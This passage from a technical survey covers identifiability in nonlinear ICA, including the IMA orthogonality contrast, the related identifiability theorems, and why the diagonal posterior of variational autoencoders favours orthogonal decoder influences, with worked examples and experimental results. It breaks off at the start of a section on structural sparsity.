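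The substitute closest to nonlinear ICA is information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). It applies when a cause c, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, completely determines an effect f(c). With p as the density of the cause, it computes

C = ∫ log|f′(c)| p(c) dc − ∫ log|f′(c)| dc

C is the covariance between the density and the logarithm of the absolute slope |f′|. If the cause's distribution and the mechanism have separate origins, C should be close to zero. With several variables, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian replaces |f′|.

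Suppose the cause c is uniform and the effect is e = c². The density of c is constant, so C is zero. If we instead treat e as the cause and c = √e as the effect, the density of e and the slope of √e are both 1/(2√e). The density is therefore highest where the function is steepest, and C is 0.5, so the method correctly picks c as the cause.

This works only because we observe both variables. In ICA the sources are hidden, and we can choose their scales. If we replace each candidate source with its percentile, independent sources become uniform and C becomes zero for any decoder. The Darmois construction already produces uniform components, and a rotated-Gaussian map keeps them uniform. Gresele and colleagues prove that IGCI therefore cannot distinguish these false solutions from the true one.

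Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) instead applies the principle inside the mixing function, to the influences of the separate sources. At the cocktail party, a speaker's influence on the recordings depends on where they stand. IMA assumes that nobody has tuned the speakers' positions to the room, the microphones or one another. A concert hall violates this assumption because its designers shape the room so that listeners hear every position on the stage about equally well, which makes the performers' influences more nearly parallel. Formally, IMA assumes that the influences are orthogonal, as randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space nearly are.

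Gresele and colleagues also give an information-theoretic interpretation based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Rescaling each independent source separately changes the data distribution, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is a sum with one term per source. This result does not particularly support orthogonality, because it holds for every invertible mixing function. Applying such a function to two distributions leaves the divergence between them unchanged, and the divergence between two distributions of independent variables is always a sum with one term per variable.

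### The IMA contrast

The influences of n sources are the edges of an n-dimensional box, usually a slanted one, whose volume is |det J|. If the edges are perpendicular, the volume equals the product of their lengths, and if not, it is smaller (Hadamard's inequality). The logarithm of the ratio between the two is the local IMA contrast:

c(s) = Σᵢ log‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log|det J(s)|

The IMA contrast of a model is the average of c(s) over the source distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the influences are orthogonal everywhere except on a set of probability zero. If there are more observed coordinates than sources, √det(JᵀJ) replaces |det J|.

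If two sources have influences (1, 0) and (1, 1), the influences have lengths 1 and √2 and their determinant is 1, so the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. With two sources, the contrast depends only on the angle α between the influences and equals −log sin α. It is only 0.015 at 80 degrees and grows without limit as the influences become parallel.

Polar coordinates give a contrast of zero. If the sources are a radius r and an angle θ, and the observation is the point (r cos θ, r sin θ), the influences are

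(cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ)

The Jacobian's columns have lengths 1 and r, and its determinant is r, so the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0. The map is not conformal, because the same change in angle moves points far from the origin further than points near it.

Element-wise reparametrisation rescales each influence, which changes both terms of the contrast by the same amount. Reordering the sources changes neither term. The contrast is therefore unaffected by the two generally accepted ambiguities of nonlinear ICA, whereas IGCI depends on the scale of the sources.

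The contrast depends on the units of the observations. The influences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if we double the first observed coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a contrast of log(5/4), or 0.22. IMA is therefore a claim about both a process and how its output is measured.

### Which false solutions the contrast excludes

Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive contrast if at least two of the observed coordinates depend on each other. The decoder of a Darmois solution has a triangular Jacobian, whose last column has a single non-zero entry, at the bottom. If the contrast were zero, the columns would be perpendicular, so the bottom entries of the other columns would have to be zero. Repeating this step for the remaining columns shows that the matrix would be diagonal. Each observed coordinate would then depend on only one of the independent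 components, so the observed coordinates would be independent, which contradicts the assumption.

The assumption is necessary. Suppose the angle in the polar example is uniform and the radius has the distribution that makes the two observed coordinates independent Gaussians. The observed coordinates are then a Darmois solution. The contrast is zero for both these coordinates and the true polar sources, so it cannot distinguish them.

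The result for rotated-Gaussian maps is narrower. If the true mixing function is conformal, applying such a map to its sources gives a positive contrast, provided that the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian source with another source. For two uniform sources and a rotation by 45 degrees, the local contrast is log cosh(z₁z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the Gaussian values of the two sources. It is zero at the point (0.9, 0.5) used earlier, 0.99 at (0.9, 0.9), and about 0.31 on average.

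These theorems cover two known ways of constructing false solutions, but they cover the second only when the mixing is conformal. They do not establish whether other false solutions have zero contrast, and Gresele and colleagues do not present a full identifiability result.

### Experiments with random mixings

Gresele and colleagues tested the theorem on Darmois solutions by mixing uniform sources with random conformal maps and training normalising flows on the mixtures. They restricted the flows to triangular Jacobians, so the flows learned the Darmois construction. For 1,000 random mixings of two sources, every learned solution had a contrast well above zero. The same held for 50 random mixings for each of two, three, five and ten sources. The contrast generally rose with the number of sources, possibly because larger problems are harder to learn. Mixing functions that were orthogonal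 but not conformal gave similar results.

They then used the contrast for training. An unrestricted flow maximised

average log-likelihood − λ × IMA contrast

with λ set to 0, 0.5 or 1. For each setting they trained 50 models with five sources and 50 with seven. Besides the mean correlation coefficient, they computed a nonlinear version of the Amari distance. This multiplies the Jacobian of the learned unmixing by that of the true mixing and measures how far the product is from a permutation matrix with rescaled entries. It is zero exactly when the model recovers the sources up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation.

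Most models fitted the data well at every λ, though a few with seven sources fitted badly. Both scores were better with the penalty than without it, and differed little between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The penalty therefore brought the flows closer to the true sources. But the true mixing functions in these runs were conformal, a class that Buchholz and colleagues later proved identifiable, so the runs are weak evidence about the wider class that IMA permits.

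### Orthogonal coordinate transformations

Mathematicians call maps with orthogonal influences orthogonal coordinate transformations, and have studied them since the nineteenth century. Buchholz and colleagues give a simple way to build many of them. Ten sources, for example, can form five pairs, with a different conformal map of the plane applied to each pair. Sources in different pairs affect different coordinates, so their influences are orthogonal. Influences within a pair are orthogonal because each planar map is conformal. Planar conformal maps are so varied that no finite set of parameters can describe the resulting class, even when there are as many observed coordinates as sources.

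The proof for conformal maps does not work for orthogonal models, because the Jacobian of the transition map between two such models need not have orthogonal columns, and no theorem like Liouville's restricts the map's form.

Some false solutions still satisfy the orthogonality condition. Suppose the data are points in three-dimensional space whose distribution looks the same after any rotation, and the sources are each point's distance from the centre, latitude and longitude. These three sources are independent, and their influences are orthogonal. But we can place the poles anywhere. If we tilt the axis by 90 degrees, the new latitude and longitude each depend on both of the old ones, and the new sources are again independent with orthogonal influences. Buchholz and colleagues prove that such solutions exist for every smooth, rotationally symmetric distribution in any number of dimensions.

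They think a theorem should exclude these cases as exceptions, as the linear theorem excludes Gaussian sources. Few data sets are perfectly symmetric, and the coordinates also stop being unique at the edge of their range, because all longitudes meet at a pole. The mixing function is invertible on the open cube of source values, but not when the cube's faces are included.

For the rest of the class, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker property called local identifiability. Suppose the true mixing function f_t changes analytically with a parameter t, such as time, meaning that its Taylor series in t converges to it. Suppose also that we know f_t completely at t = 0 and know its values for sources near the boundary of the cube at every t. Then f_t is the only analytic family of orthogonal maps that matches these known values and produces the same data distribution at every t. "Local" refers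 to gradual changes confined to the interior of the cube, and these changes may be large.

A small case shows why orthogonality has this effect. Let two uniform sources fill the unit square, and let f only stretch the axes, by factors μ₁ and μ₂. Now let the source points drift with velocity (X₁, X₂). The drift preserves the uniform distribution if

∂₁X₁ + ∂₂X₂ = 0

and, to first order, it keeps the influences orthogonal if

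μ₁² ∂₂X₁ + μ₂² ∂₁X₂ = 0

Differentiating and combining these equations gives

μ₂² ∂₁²X₁ = μ₁² ∂₂²X₁

which is the equation of a vibrating string, with one source as position and the other as time. A string at rest with its ends held still does not start moving by itself, so a drift that is zero near the boundary is zero everywhere. Without the orthogonality equation, the swirls of the previous section would be permitted. The general proof likewise turns the assumptions into differential equations for the drift and shows that zero is their only solution.

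Buchholz and colleagues did not need to assume that the boundary is known in one case, where f is a stretch followed by a rotation and the stretching factors are drawn at random. With probability one, no gradual change is then possible. In the two-source calculation, the drifts that keep the square in place are standing waves, which fit into the square only if μ₁/μ₂ is rational.

Even with local identifiability, there may be false solutions that cannot be reached by gradually changing the true one. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that full identifiability holds for "typical" mixing functions and source distributions, but they leave even the precise statement to future work.

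### A full identifiability theorem and its assumptions

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer go much further, proving that the sources of orthogonal models can be recovered up to permutation and element-wise reparametrisation. One version of the theorem allows the sources to depend on each other, but both versions assume more than orthogonality.

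The mixing function must be real-analytic, meaning that its Taylor series converges to it near every point. It must also extend regularly to the boundary, which means that when a source reaches the end of its range, the observation stays finite and no influence vanishes or becomes infinite. In the version for independent sources, this must hold after we replace each source by its percentile (possibly after a rotation that leaves the source distribution unchanged), and at most one source may be Gaussian.

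The version for dependent sources instead requires that the sources be bounded and that every combination of their values be possible, however rare. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Cartesian and polar coordinates both have orthogonal influences, so orthogonality alone cannot distinguish them. On a rectangular field, every combination of the two Cartesian coordinates can occur, but the largest possible radius depends on the angle, so the assumption selects the Cartesian coordinates. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select the polar ones.

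The remaining assumption concerns two models that fit the same data. Rescale every influence to unit length. At each observation, each model then supplies a set of perpendicular unit vectors tangent to the data surface. The matrix R of inner products between the two sets is their relative frame. If Q and Q′ contain the unit vectors of the two models as columns, and the diagonal matrices D and D′ contain the original lengths, then R = Q′ᵀQ and the Jacobian of the transition map h is

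J_h = D′⁻¹ R D

So h just permutes and reparametrises the sources if R is the same permutation matrix everywhere, up to signs. Simon and colleagues assume that R has no "purely joint variation", meaning that wherever all derivatives of R with respect to each single source are zero, all its mixed derivatives are zero too. A frame that turns by an angle of s₁s₂ violates this assumption at the origin, because it stays fixed when only one source changes but turns when both do.

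### The proof on the cube

When each model has three sources, rescaled to fill a cube, the regular extension ensures that the transition map takes the closed cube smoothly and invertibly to itself. The map therefore takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.

If the map takes the face where s₁ is at its maximum to a face where the other model's source s′₂ is constant, then moving s₂ or s₃ along the first face does not change s′₂. The only non-zero entry in the row of R for s′₂ is therefore the one for s₁, and it must be 1 or −1 because R is orthogonal. So on this face, the influence of s₁ is parallel to that of s′₂.

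Two faces meet at every edge and fix two columns of R. Orthogonality fixes the third, so R is a permutation matrix up to signs. R cannot change continuously from one such matrix to another, so it is constant along the edge. Three edges meet at each corner, one for each source, so all derivatives of R with respect to a single source are zero there.

The argument so far covers only the edges of the cube. The assumption about joint variation makes the mixed derivatives at the corner zero as well. Since R is analytic, it is constant near the corner and hence throughout the cube. Each source of one model is therefore a function of a single source of the other.

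The assumptions exclude different false solutions, and each also excludes some legitimate processes.

| Assumption | False solutions it removes | Processes it also excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal influences | Darmois solutions, if the observed coordinates are dependent | Every process whose sources have overlapping effects |
| Real analyticity | Swirls confined to the interior, since an analytic map that is the identity in one region is the identity everywhere | Functions with kinks or jumps, as when one object hides another |
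| Regular extension to the boundary | Rotated-Gaussian maps, which are infinitely steep at the edges, and the globe with movable poles | Linear mixing of unbounded sources, and objects that can turn through a full circle |
| All combinations possible (dependent sources) | The observed coordinates themselves, unless their values fill a box | Sources that limit each other, such as the positions of two solid objects |
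| No purely joint variation | The bent grid described below | Hard to say, because the condition applies to pairs of models |

The theorem excludes linear mixing with unbounded sources, so it does not contain the classical linear theorem as a special case. Apart from this exclusion, the first four assumptions are recognisable claims about how data arise, and one could argue about whether they hold for a given data set. It is much harder to do so for the assumption about joint variation.

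### Two orthogonal models with different sources

Without that assumption, the theorem fails. Let u₁ and u₂ be two sources that fill the unit square, and define two other sources by

v₁ = u₁ + 0.1 sin(πu₁) cos(πu₂)

v₂ = u₂ − 0.1 cos(πu₁) sin(πu₂)

This map is invertible. It bends the grid inside the square but sends each edge to itself. The displacement is one of the standing waves from the string equation. The new sources are mixtures of the old ones. For instance, if u₁ stays at 0.5 while u₂ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, v₁ falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

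Write k = 0.1π cos(πu₁) cos(πu₂) and m = 0.1π sin(πu₁) sin(πu₂). Choose a mixing function of v₁ and v₂ whose influences a and b are orthogonal, with squared lengths 1 − k and 1 + k. Nash's embedding theorem guarantees that an analytic function of this kind exists if there are enough observed coordinates. By the chain rule, the influences of u₁ and u₂ on the same observation are

(1 + k)a + mb and −ma + (1 − k)b

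and their inner product is

−m(1 + k)(1 − k) + m(1 − k)(1 + k) = 0

Both pairs of sources therefore have orthogonal influences. The two models produce the same data, and both are analytic, regular up to the boundary and compatible with every combination of source values. For small m, the relative frame turns in proportion to m, which is zero along every edge of the square but not inside it. So, starting from a corner, the frame stays fixed when one source changes but turns when both do, which the assumption forbids.

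The problem remains even if the sources are independent. If the points follow this displacement as a continuous flow for a short time, instead of moving in one step, the map also preserves area. Both pairs of sources can then be independent and uniform, and a suitable mixing function still exists.

Simon and colleagues defend their assumption as part of the principle of independent mechanisms. They argue that an effect that appears only when several factors vary together would be a mechanism that belongs to no single factor. They add that the assumption is ultimately a condition on each individual model. But the proof needs it for the relative frame, and R can stay constant while the frames of both models rotate together, so a condition on each frame alone does not obviously imply it. In the example above, the assumption requires us to exclude one of the two models from the permitted class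 but does not determine which. If we exclude the true one, the theorem no longer applies to the data.

The example works only when the influences of the mixing function have carefully matched lengths, so it is compatible with the conjecture that typical orthogonal models are identifiable.

### Training 720 flows

The experiments of Simon and colleagues are more directly relevant to that conjecture than to their theorem. They simulated three, six or nine sources, either independent and uniform or strongly dependent. To create the dependence, they passed random noise through an untrained flow and usually mixed in 25 per cent uniform samples, so that every combination of values remained possible. The mixing functions were either conformal or more general orthogonal maps, which they built from polar, elliptic and parabolic coordinates, surfaces of revolution and conformal maps. They trained flows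 with and without the IMA contrast as a penalty, running each of the 24 settings 30 times for a total of 720 models.

All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the sources. With the penalty, the mean correlation coefficient and the Amari distance improved substantially and were often close to perfect, for both general orthogonal and conformal maps. Dependent sources were about as easy to recover as independent ones. These results go well beyond the earlier experiments with conformal mixing.

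Recovery was worse with nine sources. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to runs where the learned source space folded onto itself and could not unfold, so they added another penalty on points near the boundary that land outside the expected range. It requires some prior knowledge of that range, though they report that training can succeed without it. Each step also needs the full Jacobian, which takes too much computation for images.

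Training did not enforce the assumption about joint variation. The good scores therefore suggest that false orthogonal solutions are rare, or hard for training to reach, when the mixing functions come from these families, but they do not show that the assumption holds.

Forré is more cautious about the theory in his August 2026 notes on ICA. In his overview of nonlinear extensions, which does not discuss the new theorem, he writes that IMA excludes the Darmois solutions but is not known to give full identifiability on its own. The rotation-symmetric data and the bent grid show that it cannot do so for every mixing function. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that it does for typical ones, but this remains unproved.

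## Why variational autoencoders favour orthogonal influences

The flows of the previous section recovered the sources only when researchers penalised the IMA contrast during training. VAEs have no such penalty, yet they often separate a few factors of simple synthetic images, although nobody designed them to. Since 2018 several groups have traced this to the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix, a simplification that reduces the computation needed for training. Because the matrix is diagonal, the noise the encoder adds to one code is uncorrelated with the noise it adds to the others.

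### The prior has no preferred axes

Given an observation x, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the codes z. The decoder f and the prior together imply a true posterior p(z|x), which gives the probability of each code once we know x. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first term measures how well the model fits the data. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which is zero only if the two are equal.

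The usual prior, independent Gaussians with unit variance, brings back the factor-rotation problem, because the likelihood stays the same if an orthogonal matrix U rotates the codes and the decoder undoes the rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that the ELBO also stays the same if the encoder rotates its output too. An encoder with an unrestricted covariance matrix Σ can do this, because UΣUᵀ is also a covariance matrix. But if Σ has to be diagonal, the encoder usually cannot make this rotation, because UΣUᵀ is usually not diagonal.

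### How a diagonal covariance breaks the tie

Suppose the decoder's output has Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. Near the best code for x, we can treat the decoder as linear, with Jacobian J. The posterior is then approximately Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is

Λ = I + JᵀJ/σ²

The identity matrix comes from the prior. The other term contains JᵀJ, the Gram matrix of the influences, because an observation determines a code more precisely when the code affects it strongly.

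The diagonal Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from this posterior has variances 1/Λₖₖ. It gets the diagonal of the precision matrix right and misses everything else. The remaining divergence is

½ (Σₖ log Λₖₖ − log det Λ)

By Hadamard's inequality, this is zero exactly when Λ is diagonal, which means that the influences are orthogonal. For small σ² the identity becomes negligible and the factors of σ² cancel, leaving

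Σₖ log‖∂f/∂zₖ‖ − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

The variational autoencoder's penalty for non-orthogonal influences approaches the local independent mechanism analysis (IMA) contrast as the decoder's noise variance σ² shrinks. For the influences (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose contrast is 0.35, the penalty is 0.09 when σ² = 1 and 0.34 when σ² = 0.01. Rotating the latent codes until the influences are perpendicular removes the penalty without changing the fit.

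The tie remains if the influences are orthogonal and equal in length, because JᵀJ is then a multiple of the identity and rotating the latents does not change it. There may also be no orthogonal decoder that reproduces the data well, in which case training has to balance fit against the penalty. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) derives the same approximate orthogonality for injective decoders and calls it a severe restriction.

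### Principal components by accident

Rolínek and colleagues explained the effect through the trade-off that sets the encoder's noise. The ELBO also equals reconstruction accuracy minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. That divergence grows as the encoder's noise shrinks, so making a code more precise raises the ELBO only if reconstruction accuracy improves by more than the divergence grows.

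Their example is a linear decoder with influences (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), whose squared lengths are 50 and 3. If the two codes carry noise with variances v₁ and v₂, the average squared error in the reconstruction is 50v₁ + 3v₂. The budget roughly fixes the product v₁v₂. If the product is 1, the lowest possible error is 24.5, reached by putting little noise on the first code and more on the second. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees makes the squared lengths 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest possible error to 52.4. The original influences are not quite perpendicular. Rotating the original codes by about 5 degrees makes the influences perpendicular and lowers the error to its minimum of 23.2.

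With a linear decoder and Gaussian data, a VAE finds the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These are unique if their variances differ, but they need not be the true sources. Suppose two standard Gaussian sources have the influences (1, 0) and (1, 1). At its optimum, a linear VAE returns codes that each have a correlation of magnitude 0.85 with one source and 0.53 with the other. The VAE objective fixes a rotation that the data leave undetermined, and here that rotation is wrong because the true influences are not perpendicular.

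Carl Allen, whose more general analysis comes later in this section, considers the original axes immaterial in such a case because no amount of data could reveal them. That is a reasonable way to describe a distribution, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to recover two particular voices from the recordings.

For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version. They held the average reconstruction fixed and let the codes around each data point rotate and the noise be redistributed. At every minimum of the resulting problem, the influences are orthogonal at every data point. The proof allows the rotation to be chosen freely at each point, but a real decoder is a single network that must fit all the points at once. The proof also assumes that each code is either precise or unused by the decoder. This assumption is realistic, because the simplified KL term it implies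 stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for at least 90 per cent of training on five data sets.

### From a preferred rotation to a penalised likelihood

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, generalise the argument. Any transformation of the codes that preserves the prior leaves the likelihood unchanged, but it may take the posterior outside the family that the encoder can represent, which lowers the best achievable ELBO. Rotating a diagonal Gaussian posterior has this effect unless some of the posterior variances are equal. They also found that other restrictions on the posterior covariance affect the decoder. On MNIST, if the encoder's noise may be correlated within groups of codes but not between them, JᵀJ tends towards the same block pattern.

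The rotation in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof therefore changes the training objective of a typical VAE. The theorem still holds, because the objective depends only on the images, and the VAE's preference helps only if the true sources have orthogonal influences. Training may also fail to reach the optimum, even when it is unique. Kumar and Poole suggest this as one reason why Locatello and colleagues found large differences between random seeds, along with finite data and the sensitivity of the scores to harmless changes of scale.

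The connection to independent mechanism analysis came from Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*. They let the decoder's noise shrink towards zero and assumed that the encoder is flexible enough to be optimal for every observation. Their theorem has two parts. The encoder's mean converges to the inverse of the decoder, which earlier work had taken for granted, and the ELBO approaches

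log p(x) − local IMA contrast

with an error of order σ². Up to that error, the VAE has the objective that Gresele and colleagues gave their flows, with the weight λ equal to 1. The theorem requires as many observed coordinates as codes, an invertible decoder with bounded first and second derivatives, and a smooth log-concave prior such as a Gaussian.

Allen has since challenged the proof. He reports that one step bounds the difference between two squared lengths by the square of the difference between the lengths. This fails for lengths 3 and 2, where the difference between the squares is 5 and the square of the difference is 1. He also reports that another step omits a cross term and a third drops a bound on the decoder's higher derivatives. These objections do not show that the conclusion is false. The linear calculation above gives the same limit without using any of the disputed steps.

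An experiment by Reizinger and colleagues is also consistent with the theorem. They fixed the decoder to a known mixing function whose influences were not orthogonal, and trained only the encoder. As the noise shrank, the ELBO approached the penalised likelihood and stayed below the ordinary likelihood by the size of the contrast. With conformal mixings of three uniform sources, smaller noise lowered the contrast and improved recovery. Recovery worsened when they added a linear map that made the influences less orthogonal.

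On images of simple shapes, their best VAE recovered horizontal position, vertical position, colour and size with correlations between 0.93 and 0.996. They had chosen these four factors because the images were likely to satisfy the orthogonality condition. They left out shape and rotation, and used a prior from the same family as the true distribution. They present their explanation as one possible mechanism, and suspect that the data sets used by Locatello and colleagues did not have orthogonal influences.

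Reizinger and colleagues also conjecture that an encoder with equal noise on all codes would favour a conformal decoder, and that a VAE of this kind could recover the sources of a conformal mixing. Recovering the sources needs a non-Gaussian prior. Rotating the codes leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged and the decoder conformal, so the rotated codes would again fit equally well.

### Allen's conditions on first and second derivatives

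A wider analysis first appeared in 2024, and its current version is Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*. Allen calls a model disentangled if the density on the data surface is a product of one-dimensional densities, each belonging to the curve that the observation follows when a single code changes. He proves that, for independent codes, this is equivalent to two conditions on the decoder:

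1. The influences are orthogonal at almost every point.
2. The length of each influence depends only on its own code.

Polar coordinates meet the first condition but not the second, because the angle's influence has length r. The second condition also rules out the globe with movable poles and the bent grid, two of the false solutions that orthogonality alone allows.

Allen's conditions are restrictive because they require the data surface to be intrinsically flat. If each influence has a length that depends only on its own code, we can rescale every code separately so that all the lengths become 1, which makes the decoder a local isometry. The conditions therefore describe the length-preserving decoders discussed earlier, with a free choice of scale for each source. By his identifiability theorem, the sources can be recovered up to order and sign if both the true mixing function and the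 decoder meet the conditions, the prior is a standard Gaussian, and the curvature of the log-density differs between the directions. For example, a linear mixing with orthogonal influences of different lengths qualifies.

The link to VAEs is a formula for the posterior precision that does not require the decoder to be nearly linear:

I + E[JᵀJ − R]/(βσ²)

Here E is the average over the encoder's distribution, and R is the sum of the second-derivative matrices of the observed coordinates, each multiplied by that coordinate's reconstruction error. The weight on the KL divergence from the prior is β, which equals 1 in an ordinary VAE and can take other values in the β-VAE variant.

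The formula is exact for the best Gaussian posterior with an unrestricted covariance. With a diagonal covariance, the optimum fixes only the diagonal entries, and the off-diagonal entries add to the penalty, so training encourages the average of JᵀJ − R to be diagonal. Allen derives his two conditions from this by assuming that JᵀJ and R are each diagonal near the code for x, and even then the second condition follows only approximately. The small-noise limit does not support the second condition, because the IMA contrast of polar coordinates is zero.

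His measurements show the same imbalance. On dSprites, a standard dataset of images of small white shapes, JᵀJ was visibly more diagonal than R. On celebrity photographs, JᵀJ had a diagonal pattern among the codes the decoder used, while R showed little structure.

Allen thinks the gaps in this chain may be why VAEs separate factors so inconsistently. He also suggests that a larger β often helps because it has the same effect as assuming more noise in the data. The posteriors widen and overlap, so the pressure towards a diagonal matrix acts over larger regions. On dSprites, both the separation of factors and the diagonality broadly rose with β when the posterior was diagonal, but showed no clear trend when it was unrestricted. The benefit of a larger β is somewhat at odds with the small-noise theory and with the conformal experiments, where less noise improved recovery. Reizinger and colleagues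 note that very small noise can make training difficult because the reconstruction error dominates the objective. Allen's remedy is to start with a high β and lower it during training, which gave sharp reconstructions and well-separated factors on dSprites.

### Removing the diagonal restriction

If the diagonal covariance causes the separation, removing it should weaken the separation. Rolínek and colleagues replaced it with a full covariance matrix, which kept the posterior Gaussian but allowed its noise to be correlated. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* describes a more drastic change, replacing the Gaussian posterior of a β-VAE with a normalising flow. The scores below range from 0 to 1, with standard deviations over repeated runs. The two studies used different scores, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

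| Study and data | Diagonal posterior | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.12 ± 0.06 (full covariance) |
| Rolínek and colleagues, nonlinear surface with two sources | 0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.42 ± 0.24 (full covariance) |
| *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, dSprites | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 (flow) |
| *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, 3DShapes | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 (flow) |

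The flow experiment used ten seeds per model and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. Its score is the disentanglement part of DCI, which is high if each code helps to predict only one factor. Four other scores also fell on both data sets. The large spread on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes with a single object, shows that the diagonal posterior allows good separation but does not reliably produce it.

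Besides changing the correlations between codes, the flow let the posterior take curved and other non-Gaussian shapes, and it added trainable parameters. Simon and colleagues argue that this extra flexibility should have helped the codes match the independent prior, so the loss of orthogonality probably caused the drop. However, the published scores measure separation, not the angles between influences. The full-covariance experiment is a cleaner test, and Rolínek and colleagues measured the decoder's distance from orthogonality in it. On dSprites, this distance was 0.76 with the diagonal posterior, 1.73 with the full one and 1.86 for a random decoder. The difference was smaller on MNIST, where the distance was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 for the full-covariance version and 2.11 for a random decoder.

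Independence of the codes also matters, but it is not enough. A plain normalising flow has the same Gaussian prior as a VAE but no diagonal posterior. On simulated data with six independent sources and orthogonal influences, Simon and colleagues report a mean correlation coefficient of 0.71 for plain flows, 0.82 for VAEs and 0.96 for flows with the IMA penalty. The β-TCVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between codes, reached 0.89. VAEs, which favour orthogonality only implicitly, thus recovered the sources less well than flows with an explicit penalty, even on data chosen to suit both.

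### Entropy-ordered flows

To make the explicit penalty practical to compute for images, Galperin and Köthe's *From Core to Detail* (2026) picks one influence at random for each image and multiplies the logarithm of its length by the number of codes. On average, this equals the penalty's sum over all influences, and a training step takes only 2.5 times as long as it does for a plain flow. After training, Galperin and Köthe rank the codes by entropy, a measure of how much the data vary along each one, and call the result an entropy-ordered flow.

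They trained these flows and several VAEs on 28 × 28 pixel photographs of celebrities and compared the IMA contrast of the main codes. They also counted stable features, meaning codes whose influences point in similar directions (an average squared cosine of at least 0.5) in two runs with different seeds. On dSprites and 3DShapes, where the factors are known, they computed the mutual information gap (MIG), which is high if one code carries much more information about a factor than any other code does.

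| Model | Contrast, faces | Stable features, faces | MIG, dSprites | MIG, 3DShapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 0.04 | 121 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| FactorVAE | 0.38 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.55 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.77 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Plain flow | 1.6 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

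The VAEs were more orthogonal than the plain flow but far less orthogonal than the flows with a penalty. This is consistent with a weak, indirect preference for orthogonality, but contrasts are strictly comparable only between models with the same number of codes, and the VAEs had 32 while the flows had 2,352. Having fewer codes also limits how many stable features a VAE can have.

Principal component analysis, whose solution is unique, found about 650 stable features in the same photographs, so stability again does not prove that a feature is a true factor. On the data with known factors, the more orthogonal flow had no consistent advantage. It scored worse than the β-TCVAE on both datasets by MIG, but by DCI it had the highest score on 3DShapes (0.52) and one of the lowest on dSprites (0.07). Strengthening the penalty to λ = 10 made the flow closer to linear and reduced both its fit and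 its stability. Galperin and Köthe conjecture that orthogonal decoders with independent codes cannot fit every distribution, so they recommend the condition only as a soft penalty.

Many of the features in their face model, such as gaze direction, affect only a small part of the image. The most localised one changes about 3 per cent of the pixels, though the objective does not reward locality. The network's architecture does not explain it either, because a fully connected flow found the same local features after Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of all the images in the same way. Sources that change separate sets of pixels always have orthogonal influences, but influences can also be orthogonal when they overlap in every pixel.

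## Sparse and diverse patterns of influence

Other restrictions concern which observed coordinates each source changes, and how strongly, rather than the angles between influences. At the cocktail party, a quiet speaker in a corner may reach only the nearest microphones. If every voice reaches a different set of microphones, those differences might be enough to tell the voices apart.

### Why mixing sources usually adds entries

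Row i of the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the observed coordinate xᵢ with respect to all the sources. The support of J is the set of pairs (i, j) for which ∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ is non-zero for at least one setting of the sources, so a microphone that picks up a speaker only when a door is open still counts as depending on that speaker.

Suppose that three observed coordinates depend on the sources {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, so the support has six entries. A competing model replaces s₁ and s₂ with two mixtures of them. The first coordinate still depends on two sources, but the second and third now each depend on both mixtures and on s₃, which raises the total to eight. A training procedure that minimizes the size of the support would not select the model with the mixtures.

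The pattern {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3}, {3} also has six entries but gives no such protection. If s₂ + s₃ replaces s₂, the first coordinate still depends on all three sources, the second on the new source and s₃, and the third on s₃ alone. The support is unchanged, so its size cannot be used to detect the replacement.

### The structural sparsity theorem

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a theorem. They consider independent sources and an equal number of observed coordinates, and make four assumptions:

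1. The mixing function f is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
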